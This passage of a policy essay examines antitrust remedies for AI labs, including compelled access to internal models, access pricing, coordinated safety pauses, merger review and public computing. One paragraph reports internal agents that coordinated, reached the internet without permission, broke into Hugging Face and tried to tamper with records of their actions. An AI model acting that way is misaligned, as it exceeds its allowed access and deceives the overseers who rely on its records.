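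Google appealed in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). It also asked Mehta to pause the data sharing, arguing that it could not recover its trade secrets if it later won (The Star, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). Mehta refused in May, more than five and a half years into the case, because the sharing was "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is lined up for access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

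The government has also appealed, because it wants Mehta to reconsider whether to ban Google's payments to distributors. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its final brief on October 21, 2026. Both sides have asked for one as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The appeal matters for AI because Mehta ordered Google to share data as a remedy for exclusive contracts, not for a refusal to deal. The order was meant to undo the effects of those contracts, which had brought Google extra searches and kept useful data from its competitors. If a leading lab broke the law in some other way, for example by paying cloud companies not to serve rivals, a court might likewise order it to share something it could otherwise have kept. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that supports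 Google's appeal, objects that the order creates duties to deal without evidence that sharing will cure any particular violation, and that it reaches AI markets that the trial did not cover. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) replies that Mehta made detailed findings on what the contracts had caused, and that Google need not hand over data that is mainly the product of engineering and innovation. An AI research system is almost entirely a product of engineering and innovation, so even if the order survives, it will only weakly support requiring a lab to share one.

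### Using an internal model from outside

A lab could let a rival use an unreleased model over the internet while keeping the model on its own machines. A rival that passed security vetting would get a better research tool months early. The lab would lose some computing power and its exclusive use of the model.

A judge could adapt terms from the order against Google. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its US searches, and the cap then falls over five years to push the competitor to improve its own search engine. A lab's rival could similarly be allowed to run up to 40% of its research on the hosted model at first, and much less a year or two later. This would partly answer the objection that access makes rivals lazy. Google only has to answer searches from human users, but a judge would have to drop that condition for a lab because research agents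 generate most of their requests automatically.

Even on good terms, a rival using a hosted model would be worse off than the lab's own researchers. The rival's requests would send its code, data and often its best ideas through the lab's machines. Google may keep and use competitors' searches only as far as its most restrictive existing contract allows. An AI lab could accept the same limit, but a breach would be hard to prove because the lab could say it had thought of the idea itself. Even if the lab deleted every request, it could still tell from its billing records when the rival was preparing something big.

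The lab would also control how fast the model responds to rivals. Suppose an experiment needs 2,000 model responses, one after another. It takes an hour and 40 minutes at 3 seconds per response and two hours at 3.6 seconds, so a rival running such experiments around the clock at the slower speed would finish a sixth fewer. The order requires Google to serve competitors as fast as its other outside customers, which may be slower than it serves itself. An unreleased model has no other outside customers, so an auditor would have to compare the service the rival gets with what the lab's own staff get.

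The most important term is which version of the model the lab must share. If a lab improves its model every two months and hosts only the previous version for a rival, the rival always works with an older tool. A judge could require the lab to host any model that its own researchers had used for more than 30 days. An auditor could then check for breaches in the lab's records of how much computing power each model used. OpenAI evidently keeps such records, since it could measure what happened when it restricted Astra. The lab would still have a 30-day lead, and it could extend that lead by calling each small update a new model.

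### Agent hours, chips and findings

A quota of research-agent time would let the rival use the lab's agents and tools as well as its model. If the lab's agents work a million hours a month, a 5% quota is 50,000 hours, and a lab with no idle chips would lose those hours from its own research. Hours are easy to count, but a lab could meet the quota with badly configured agents. An auditor could test for this by secretly submitting the same task through the rival's account and a lab researcher's account. The task could be speeding up training code, an exercise Anthropic already gives its models. Some difference in results would be legitimate, because agents built around the lab's own code will do better on that code.

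An order to share computing capacity would be the simplest to write and check. It would specify the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and the rival could measure their speed and report outages. The rival would run its own software, so the lab would learn less about the rival's research. But the lab would lose that capacity for its own work, and a lab that rents its chips from a cloud company might have no right to share them.

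Disclosing findings would use none of the lab's computing power, and the rival would benefit for as long as the methods stayed useful. But the lab would permanently lose its exclusive use of them. A breach would be very hard to detect, because a rival can't complain about a method it doesn't know exists. Auditors would have to compare the training code for each new model with the methods the lab had disclosed, and judge whether the lab had described them well enough for others to use. A judge could let the lab wait six months before disclosing a finding, which would protect more of its lead but make some findings useless to the rival.

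### Three ways to set the price

The order against Google requires it to supply data at marginal cost (the extra cost of providing it) and search results on financial terms no worse than those its other customers get. Marginal cost makes sense when a company gained its advantage illegally. But sharing an AI research finding costs almost nothing, so a lab paid only marginal cost would recover none of what it had lawfully spent on hundreds of failed experiments.

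Other cost-based rules add a share of fixed costs, as TELRIC did for telephone lines. A judge could instead require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Companies with patents in a technical standard usually promise to license them on these terms, and courts often work out the price from comparable licences. An English judge did this in 2017 for Unwired Planet's mobile phone patents. The method works for a model with hundreds of paying customers, but courts would have no comparable licences for an unreleased model, because nobody has bought a licence to one.

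The efficient component pricing rule, which the economists William Baumol and Robert Willig developed, compensates the owner for the sales it loses:

access price = incremental cost of access + profit the owner forgoes by granting it

Suppose a lab sells a coding assistant for $100 a month. Running the model costs it $30 per customer, and support and marketing cost $20, which leaves $50. A start-up with the same support and marketing costs wants to sell its own assistant, built on the lab's model, for $100.

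| Pricing rule | Access price per customer | What the start-up keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $30 | $50 |
| Cost plus a $12 share of training | $42 | $38 |
| FRAND, if similar customers pay $60 | $60 | $20 |
| Efficient component pricing | $80 | $0 |

Under the last rule, the lab earns $50 whichever company wins the customer, so it has no financial reason to obstruct the start-up. The start-up can undercut the lab only if it is more efficient. For example, if it can do support and marketing for $15, it breaks even at $95. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted the rule in a dispute over telephone connections.

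The main objection is that the rule protects whatever profit the owner was already making. If the lab earns $50 per customer only because it has a monopoly, customers keep paying monopoly prices. The forgone profit also depends on what share of the start-up's customers would otherwise have bought the lab's assistant. If only half would have, the lab forgoes an average of $25 per customer and the access price falls to $55. A court could estimate that share from sales records and customer surveys.

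### Pricing a research lead

No such records exist for a research lead. Suppose a rival wants to rent a lab's research agents, which would cost the lab $200 million to provide. Without them, the rival would need six months to match the lab's current model, and the lab earns an extra $500 million for each month it stays ahead. The profit the lab would forgo by renting out the agents therefore depends on how many months they would save the rival.

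As a rough guide, suppose the agents would make the rival 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, the range METR estimates for Anthropic. At 1.1 times, the rival saves about two weeks and the lab forgoes about $270 million, so the access price is $470 million. At 2.9 times, the rival saves almost four months and the lab forgoes nearly $2 billion, so the price is about $2.2 billion.

Even that range assumes that the rival only catches up. If it used the agents to build a better system than the lab's, the lab could lose far more than its six-month lead was worth. If r is above 1, meaning that research speeds up as AI improves, a month's lead today could also become a much larger advantage later, in products that do not exist yet. A court can observe thousands of customers choosing between coding assistants, but it can observe the rival catching up only once, and it cannot observe how long that would have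 taken without the agents.

A judge could postpone the pricing problem by giving the lab a royalty on models that the rival builds with the agents. Someone would still have to decide how much of those models' revenue was due to the agents.

Each side's argument about price would also weaken its argument about access. The rival would have to justify a low price by saying that the agents save it little time, which undermines its claim that it cannot compete without them, while the lab would have to justify a high price by saying that its lead depends on them. If the judge had already found the agents indispensable, the lab's forgone profit would presumably be very large, so efficient component pricing would make access most expensive for the rivals with the strongest claim to it.

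## Would compelled access make advanced AI more or less dangerous?

An access price compensates the lab that has to share, but not the outsiders who would bear most of the harm if a rival let thieves copy the model or lost control of its agents. Sharing makes that danger worse. But it may reduce the danger that one company's research system becomes so much better than any other that nobody can restrain its owner, which would also harm outsiders.

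### If one lab pulls far ahead

According to Chan and colleagues, the checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government "work only while no actor ...". A lab with secret access to a much stronger system could work out how to persuade particular decision-makers. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, most obviously in cyberspace, and its rivals might threaten or attack first to prevent that. Later, if AI systems ran key parts of the state, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

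Politicians and economists both worry about concentrated power in AI. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in September of an "extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey as saying that market power in AI lowers displaced workers' wages and raises the price of AI.

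A rival with a comparable system could limit the leader's power. Its agents could look for the software weaknesses that the leader's agents had found and warn the software's owners. The rival could also tell a government whether the leader's claims about its own models were plausible, and customers could switch to it if the leader made unreasonable demands. Chan and colleagues agree that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. They also want citizens and civil society to get timely access to AI systems that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

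The leading labs currently seem to be a few months apart, so they already constrain one another without a court order. Compelled access would mainly serve as insurance in case one lab's lead began to compound, because a lawsuit started then would probably finish too late.

### If more labs hold the same system

Suppose each lab with a copy of a model has an independent 3% chance of having it stolen in a given year. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then 3% with one lab, about 14% with five and about 26% with ten. Careless labs add more risk. Giving access to a single rival with a 10% chance of theft raises the total from 3% to about 13%, almost as much as giving access to four rivals with a 3% chance each. A court that later cancels a rival's licence can't recover a copy that has already been stolen.

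The harm from misusing a model depends on the field. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, so wider access might do little damage. It could do more in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time.

AI systems can also cause harm without being stolen. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, roughly 1,200 of its internal agents were assigned to complete cybersecurity tests separately. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Each additional company running agents on that scale creates another chance for a similar incident, even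 if its security against outsiders is excellent.

Sharing also leaves a cautious leader with less time. A lab that is six months ahead can spend four months studying a worrying model before improving it further and still be two months ahead. If an access order has already cut its lead to two months, the same delay puts it two months behind. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the resulting trap, in which each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause training for six months, but no lab did.

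But a lead protects the public only if the lab uses it to work on safety, and present leads are too short for much of that work. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, but by OpenAI's own later account the pause ended on October 1, after less than two weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. No lab appears to be a year ahead, so secrecy alone can't provide that much time.

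Keeping the shared model on the leader's machines would greatly reduce the risk of theft. It would also make the rival a poor check on the leader, because the leader could read the rival's requests and cut off its access in a serious conflict. The rival needs its own copy to act independently, but that is the riskiest form of access. Under the legal tests, a court would find a system indispensable only once others had no realistic chance of matching it, and by then the system would probably be at its most dangerous to copy.

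For now, the risks of giving copies to rivals seem to outweigh the benefit, because several competing labs already provide the check that sharing would add. The balance would be much less clear if one lab were far ahead of the others.

### Access for people who do not compete

Auditors, safety researchers and governments could help restrain a lab without building a second one. Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", an outside team from a group such as METR with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and freedom to publish what they find. A dozen such people would add little to the risk of theft at a company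 with thousands of staff, and they would not be building a competing model.

Their weakness is that they can only report. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the commentator Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Access also doesn't guarantee publication, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed.

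Chan and colleagues suggest that the law could require independent evaluation before a lab uses a system internally, or place auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. Constantin notes that the EU has had binding rules on much of this since August 2025. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

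Safety researchers need more access than auditors because they have to run experiments on a model as well as inspect records. Access over the internet would often be enough, with limits on subjects such as biology. Amodei calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, and outsiders might find things that a lab's own staff missed or had little reason to look for.

A government can act on what it learns, so it is a stronger check than a private auditor but also a bigger threat if it goes beyond inspection. If officials could run the research system for their own purposes, they would have the same excessive power that people fear in a lab. Chan and colleagues therefore want safeguards on governments' own use of AI, such as telling the public key facts about the systems they run. A right to test a model at the lab, without taking a copy, should give a government much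 of what it needs to judge the danger.

This would give the public early warning about a dominant lab at far lower risk than giving its rivals copies of the model. However, it would not lower prices or help a start-up.

### The labs' request to slow down together

Since at least 2025, Anthropic had been asking regulators to explain what safety coordination antitrust law allows, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In June 2026, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

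Amodei's essay of September 12 turned this into a plan. He was worried that AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. After embedded evaluators, his plan called for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally for an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments.

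Amodei recognised that some of this would be legally difficult for competitors. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he asked the US government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work need not wait for an exemption.

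On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind them in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and executives who publicly welcome an essay haven't necessarily agreed on anything. Private messages in which the companies settled on a limit or a date would make the case far stronger.

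US officials were mostly hostile to the plan. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, companies asking for both regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption. President Trump blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" and did not want to lose ground to China (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

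By early October the labs were apparently seeking more than a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

European leaders differed in emphasis. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing on September 16, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). A day later the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, spoke about the need to regulate AI companies, and the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* summarizes her view of competition. That view has some merit, since customers can punish an unsafe lab only if they have another to turn to. But Amodei blames commercial rivalry for a "race to the bottom", and customers may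 not notice a danger that falls mostly on other people. The Law360 article also reports that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

On September 29, leading AI executives signed a model safety accord with Trump. Lau and colleagues count it among that month's voluntary measures. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. As of early December, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted an exemption, and the court does not appear to have ruled in the subscribers' suit.

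### Sharing by order, slowing by agreement

The rules on monopolists could one day make a leading lab share its system, which would shorten the lead that lets it slow down alone. Merger review can also favour openness. Bologa reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face could tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Rules on agreements, such as section 1 of the Sherman Act, could stop several labs from slowing down together. The rules on monopolists and agreements both rest on the belief that customers do best when companies compete hard, which fits poorly with a technology that may become dangerous if it improves too fast.

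Under section 1, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn some agreements outright, including plain agreements to limit output, and Felstead thinks a joint pause could look like one of those. In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, others pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet set safety thresholds. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause. A formal contract between the labs is the riskiest version, and separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, fall in between. The commitments and checks that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an agreement.

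Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to safety arguments about AI, because its worst risks fall on people who are not party to any transaction. But a lab's lawyers may not want to take that risk, since the lab could face triple damages and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

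The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts in November about an exemption. Most opposed one, but many would welcome guidance, including business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the existing routes allow more coordination than the argument over a waiver suggests. An article in Lawfare proposed guidance saying that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security.

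These measures would help more with shared research and testing than with a full pause. Felstead's cleanest solution for a pause is a statute that requires labs to stop at set capability thresholds, because labs that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a statute would also make access less dangerous, because a rival that had gained access would have to stop at the same point as the leader.

### Telling a safety reason from an excuse

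The engineers' case concerned an agreement, but a lab that refuses access on its own can defend itself more easily, because both American and European law can accept security as a reason for one firm's refusal. The same safety argument may therefore give a strong defense to one lab that shuts out a rival but little defense to several labs that slow down together.

Critics already suspect the labs' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares safety rules favoured by a leading lab to approval rules that drug companies might write to keep cheap generics off the market. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts cited a long history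 of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Still, a lab can sincerely fear its model and also profit from withholding it, so a court would learn more from the lab's conduct than from its interests.

The best evidence of whether a lab's safety objection is sincere would be how it treats the system itself. If it refuses a well-vetted rival access because its research agents might escape their controls, yet runs the same agents day and night with no extra safeguards, it evidently isn't very worried. The objection deserves to be believed if the lab has cut the agents' permissions, let outside evaluators watch them and put off its own next training run, because it has then accepted limits on its own work. This comparison is less useful when the objection is about theft, because a lab may reasonably trust its own security more than a rival's. In that case, a court could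 ask whether the rival's security was worse than that of partners the lab had accepted.

A risk assessment from before the rival's request for access is much stronger evidence than one that the lab's lawyers commissioned afterwards, and embedded evaluators could testify to what the lab knew at the time. A court should also ask whether the lab offered anything less risky, such as a hosted version of the model that refuses to work on biology.

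Of the reasons a lab might give for refusing access, the hardest to test is that faster progress by any rival is itself dangerous. No safeguard would address this concern, and it could justify refusing every rival indefinitely. A lab that relies on it should have to show that it has slowed its own progress too.

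## Would regulation or merger control work better than a court order?

Even if a rival proved that a lab's safety objection was only an excuse, it would probably win too late to use the system it had asked for. Four well-known access cases took between nine and fifteen years.

| Case | Start | First decision | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI v. AT&T | March 1974 | 1980 | 1985 | 11 years |
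| Microsoft (EU) | December 1998 | March 2004 | September 2007 | almost 9 years |
| Google Shopping | November 2009 | June 2017 | September 2024 | almost 15 years |
| Slovak Telekom | April 2009 | October 2014 | March 2021 | almost 12 years |

Slovak Telekom starts with the European Commission's own investigation, and the others start with a competitor's complaint or lawsuit. A Commission decision normally binds a company while it appeals, so the wait for a first decision matters more to a rival than the total time including appeals. That wait was still between five and eight years. Even a binding order may not produce usable access. Microsoft overcharged for the information it had to disclose until October 2007, nine years after Sun had asked for it. The Commission later fined Microsoft another €899 million for this, reduced to €860 million on appeal.

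Goldstein and Salib counted four companies that could each claim to have had the best AI model at some point over two to three years, so the lead has been changing hands at least once a year. At that rate, five companies could lead the field before a court reached its first decision, and the defendant might no longer be dominant when it lost. The threat of triple damages could still discourage other labs from breaking the law, but a late judgment wouldn't get the rival a research system in time.

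### Acting before the final ruling

Interim orders are much faster. The Commission made Meta reopen WhatsApp to competing AI assistants less than eight months after Meta announced its ban on them. But the Commission has rarely used this power. In July 2001 it ordered IMS Health to license its map of German sales areas while the investigation continued, and an EU judge suspended the order within months. The Commission did not issue another interim order until 2019.

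American courts are reluctant to issue preliminary injunctions that create a new business relationship. MCI won a preliminary injunction against AT&T but lost it on appeal less than four months later.

An interim order would therefore work best for a start-up in Windsurf's position. A judge could keep the old contract running for a year and let the lab cut the start-up off later if it won the case. A rival that wants an unreleased system has no contract to extend, and if the lab had to disclose secrets to that rival, winning the case would not undo the disclosure.

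### Regulating AI as a utility

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes the main academic case for rules set in advance. It divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that a few companies control the first three. It proposes borrowing from the law that governs railroads, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. A regulator could require equal treatment of customers, set prices, make systems work together, or keep a company out of a neighbouring business.

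Regulation would almost certainly require a new statute from Congress, because courts have recently stopped American agencies from extending old statutes to cover railway switching and broadband. Congress has not passed one for AI, and the neutrality rule proposed in January 2026 has not been adopted.

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the criticism that AI changes too quickly to regulate. They argue that the basic structure of the supply chain is fairly stable, and that many of the harms do not depend on how good the models are. Their argument looks right for cloud computing. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* found that the two companies had held leading positions for nearly two decades. The argument is much less convincing for models, where Google lost more than half its share of business spending in a year.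 A regulator could reasonably set long-term rules for cloud companies, but if it set a price for a particular model, that price might be out of date by the end of the hearing.

Utility rules, like the railways' common carrier duty, would also do little about internal research unless the legislature wrote it in.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU already has a law of this general kind, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers ten types of "core platform service", including search engines, app stores and cloud computing. A company is presumed to be a "gatekeeper" if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a smaller service after an investigation. The gatekeeper then has six months to comply with a fixed set of duties. Nobody has to prove that it is dominant or that its service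 is indispensable. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets*).

Generative AI is not on the Digital Markets Act's (DMA) list of core platform services. Many respondents to a public consultation wanted the DMA to cover AI fully, but the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, concluded that the law needed no revision. The Commission thought it was too early to judge rules that gatekeepers had been following for only two years.

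The DMA covers only listed categories of service, so it treats similar companies differently. It can apply to Google's AI where Google builds it into Android or its search engine. ICLE points out that a company selling only a standalone AI service falls outside the DMA, however large it becomes, unless the service fits a listed category. The Commission is considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which the DMA defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. A chatbot that books flights might qualify, but a model that developers simply access over the internet probably would not. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that law deals mainly with harmful content and gives competitors no right to use the model.

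The DMA is fast for types of service it already covers. The Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and designated both on December 8, 2026. The companies have until June 2027 to comply, about 19 months after the investigation began. But the law itself took more than three years to get from its proposal in December 2020 to its first compliance deadline in March 2024. Adding a category for AI models could also take a long time.

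Designation will also give AI developers only limited help. Amazon and Microsoft must make it easier for customers to move their data and switch software. But the DMA's duty to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so a start-up could not use it to demand chips from a cloud company. A separate investigation is still examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing.

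The European Commission's *DMA Review* lists five concerns about AI: connections with operating systems, gatekeepers favouring their own AI, access to data, dependence on cloud companies, and cooperation between regulators. A lab's use of its own unreleased models is not among them.

### Separating models from applications

A stronger rule would stop a company that sells model access from also selling applications. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that owned a coal mine had a reason to delay a competing mine's coal. The AT&T break-up removed a similar motive. A lab with no coding assistant of its own would gain nothing by slowing service to companies that sell one.

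However, separation would not have removed every motive in the Windsurf case, because OpenAI, the start-up's expected buyer, would still have been a competing model developer.

The line between a model and an application is also hard to draw. Narechania and Sitaraman treat ChatGPT as an application and GPT-4 as the model underneath it. That distinction works for a simple chatbot, but labs now train models to write code, use tools and check their own work, so much of what makes a coding agent useful is inside the model. A lab could comply with a ban on applications and still sell a model that needs almost nothing added to it.

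Separating research from model supply would be harder still, because the research produces the models and also uses them as tools. After a split, the research company would have no agents and the model company would soon have nothing new to sell.

American courts can break up a company that has violated the Sherman Act, but the judge in the Google search case refused to make Google sell even its browser. EU law allows a break-up for abuse of dominance, but generally only if no less burdensome order would work equally well. A legislature could require separation without proof of a violation, but it would need to be very confident that the split would work, because a failed one is difficult to reverse. No leading AI lab appears to face an order to split up.

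### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Merger review can stop a bottleneck from forming. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so the government doesn't have to wait until a company has harmed anyone. The merging companies also want permission to close the deal, so they have a reason to answer questions quickly and offer concessions.

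The biggest current test of merger control in AI is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, announced on September 3, 2026. According to Nvidia's figures in Fortune (2026), more than 18 million people use the platform, and it hosts over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Nvidia sells most of the chips that run those models.

Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says that US Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia could, for example, make models run better on its own chips than on a competitor's, or show those models to users first. It has promised to keep the platform open and not to require its chips. But Nvidia would still see which models and datasets were becoming popular and could plan its own products accordingly, as Axios'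 *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out.

Hugging Face would be a poor candidate for an essential facility today because developers can put the same files on another website, although they would lose much of the audience. Merger review can deal with this weaker kind of dependence because authorities assess whether a merger would weaken competition and don't need proof that competitors could not survive.

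The department could sue to block the deal or negotiate conditions, which can amount to a duty to provide access. The European Commission approved Microsoft's 2023 purchase of the game maker Activision after Microsoft promised competing cloud gaming services free licences for ten years. A similar condition could require Hugging Face to treat every chipmaker alike and to keep users' data away from Nvidia's sales staff. Somebody would have to monitor compliance for years, but they could use Hugging Face's current practices as a baseline, which a judge ordering access to a secret research system would lack.

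As of early December, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The Justice Department is also continuing a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up, 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

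The Groq deal also shows how companies may avoid merger review. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company. Stan reports that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a review. Investments may also fall outside merger review. In 2024 and 2025 Britain's competition authority looked at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

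The larger gap in merger control is that it does not cover internal growth. If a lab builds a dominant research system with its own staff and rented chips, there is no merger to review. Merger control could still stop the lab from buying a close competitor, which would at least preserve another source of comparable models.

### Public computing power

A government can also give researchers resources without taking anything from a lab. This is one form of what Narechania and Sitaraman call a public option, a public service offered alongside private ones. It requires a budget but no finding that anyone broke the law, and it would help universities.

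In January 2024 the United States began a pilot that gives researchers computing time from public agencies and companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened that year with 5,448 chips. The company xAI had built its own cluster of 100,000 chips in 2024, about 18 times as many, and leading labs have expanded a great deal since.

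The main weakness of a public machine is its size, because hundreds of research groups share it, while a lab can put most of its chips to work on a few projects. Public chips also don't come with a leading lab's model. Researchers could run open-weight models on them, but these have recently been about four months behind the leading models on average. Open-weight models are good enough for a lot of science, but they would not let a public laboratory keep up with the leading labs' own AI research. To keep up, a government would also have to pay to train its own model, which others might then want to steal.

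### Reports from inside the labs

Courts and regulators currently have to guess how much a lab's internal system helps it. Chan and colleagues want labs to report a standard set of figures. Some would indicate how likely research is to accelerate by itself, and others, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI, would indicate whether that acceleration has begun. Labs would also report incidents involving a model and explain how they decide to widen its internal use.

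California, New York and the EU have introduced reporting rules for advanced AI since 2025. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either don't adequately cover internal research use or don't specify what to measure. They propose the strictest duties for companies at the frontier of automated research or above a set level of capability.

The US Federal Trade Commission could start gathering information without a new law. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. It used this power in January 2024 to study AI partnerships involving five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and published a report a year later. In a second study, it could ask labs how long they use their models before release and how much computing power they give those models.

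Common definitions would be important because a lab that could choose its own measure might report the share of code its models wrote. At Anthropic, that share was far higher than the share of research the models completed with little supervision. Detailed reports should also stay confidential, since competitors could use them to learn which methods work or to coordinate their plans.

Reporting doesn't give a start-up access to a model or stop a lab from pulling ahead. But it is the only measure here designed to reveal what happens inside labs before anyone has proved a violation, and a mistake would waste little more than some staff time.

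### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI is not a natural monopoly is also the best argument for doing nothing yet. If rivals keep catching up cheaply, an access rule would burden labs whose advantages would soon disappear anyway. It might also protect the current leaders, because large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and auditors needed to comply.

The reply is that waiting is safe only if the government can still act later. Narechania and Sitaraman think delay gives AI companies time to entrench their political and economic power, which makes weak regulation or none more likely. Chan and colleagues warn that once AI-driven research takes off, "the window for action may close", and that legal safeguards can take years to set up. In the two-lab example, when r was 1.2, a six-month lead became a twentyfold advantage in three years. None of the four access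 cases had produced a first decision within three years.

A small calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose an access rule would cost the public $10 billion in lost investment, while one lab's permanent lead would cost it $200 billion. A rule certain to prevent that lead would be worth adopting if the chance of the lead was above 5%. If the rule had only a one in four chance of preventing it, the chance of the lead would have to be above 20%. Supporters of a rule therefore have to show both that the danger is large and that the rule would work, and the second is difficult to show for a research system that no outsider has ever used.

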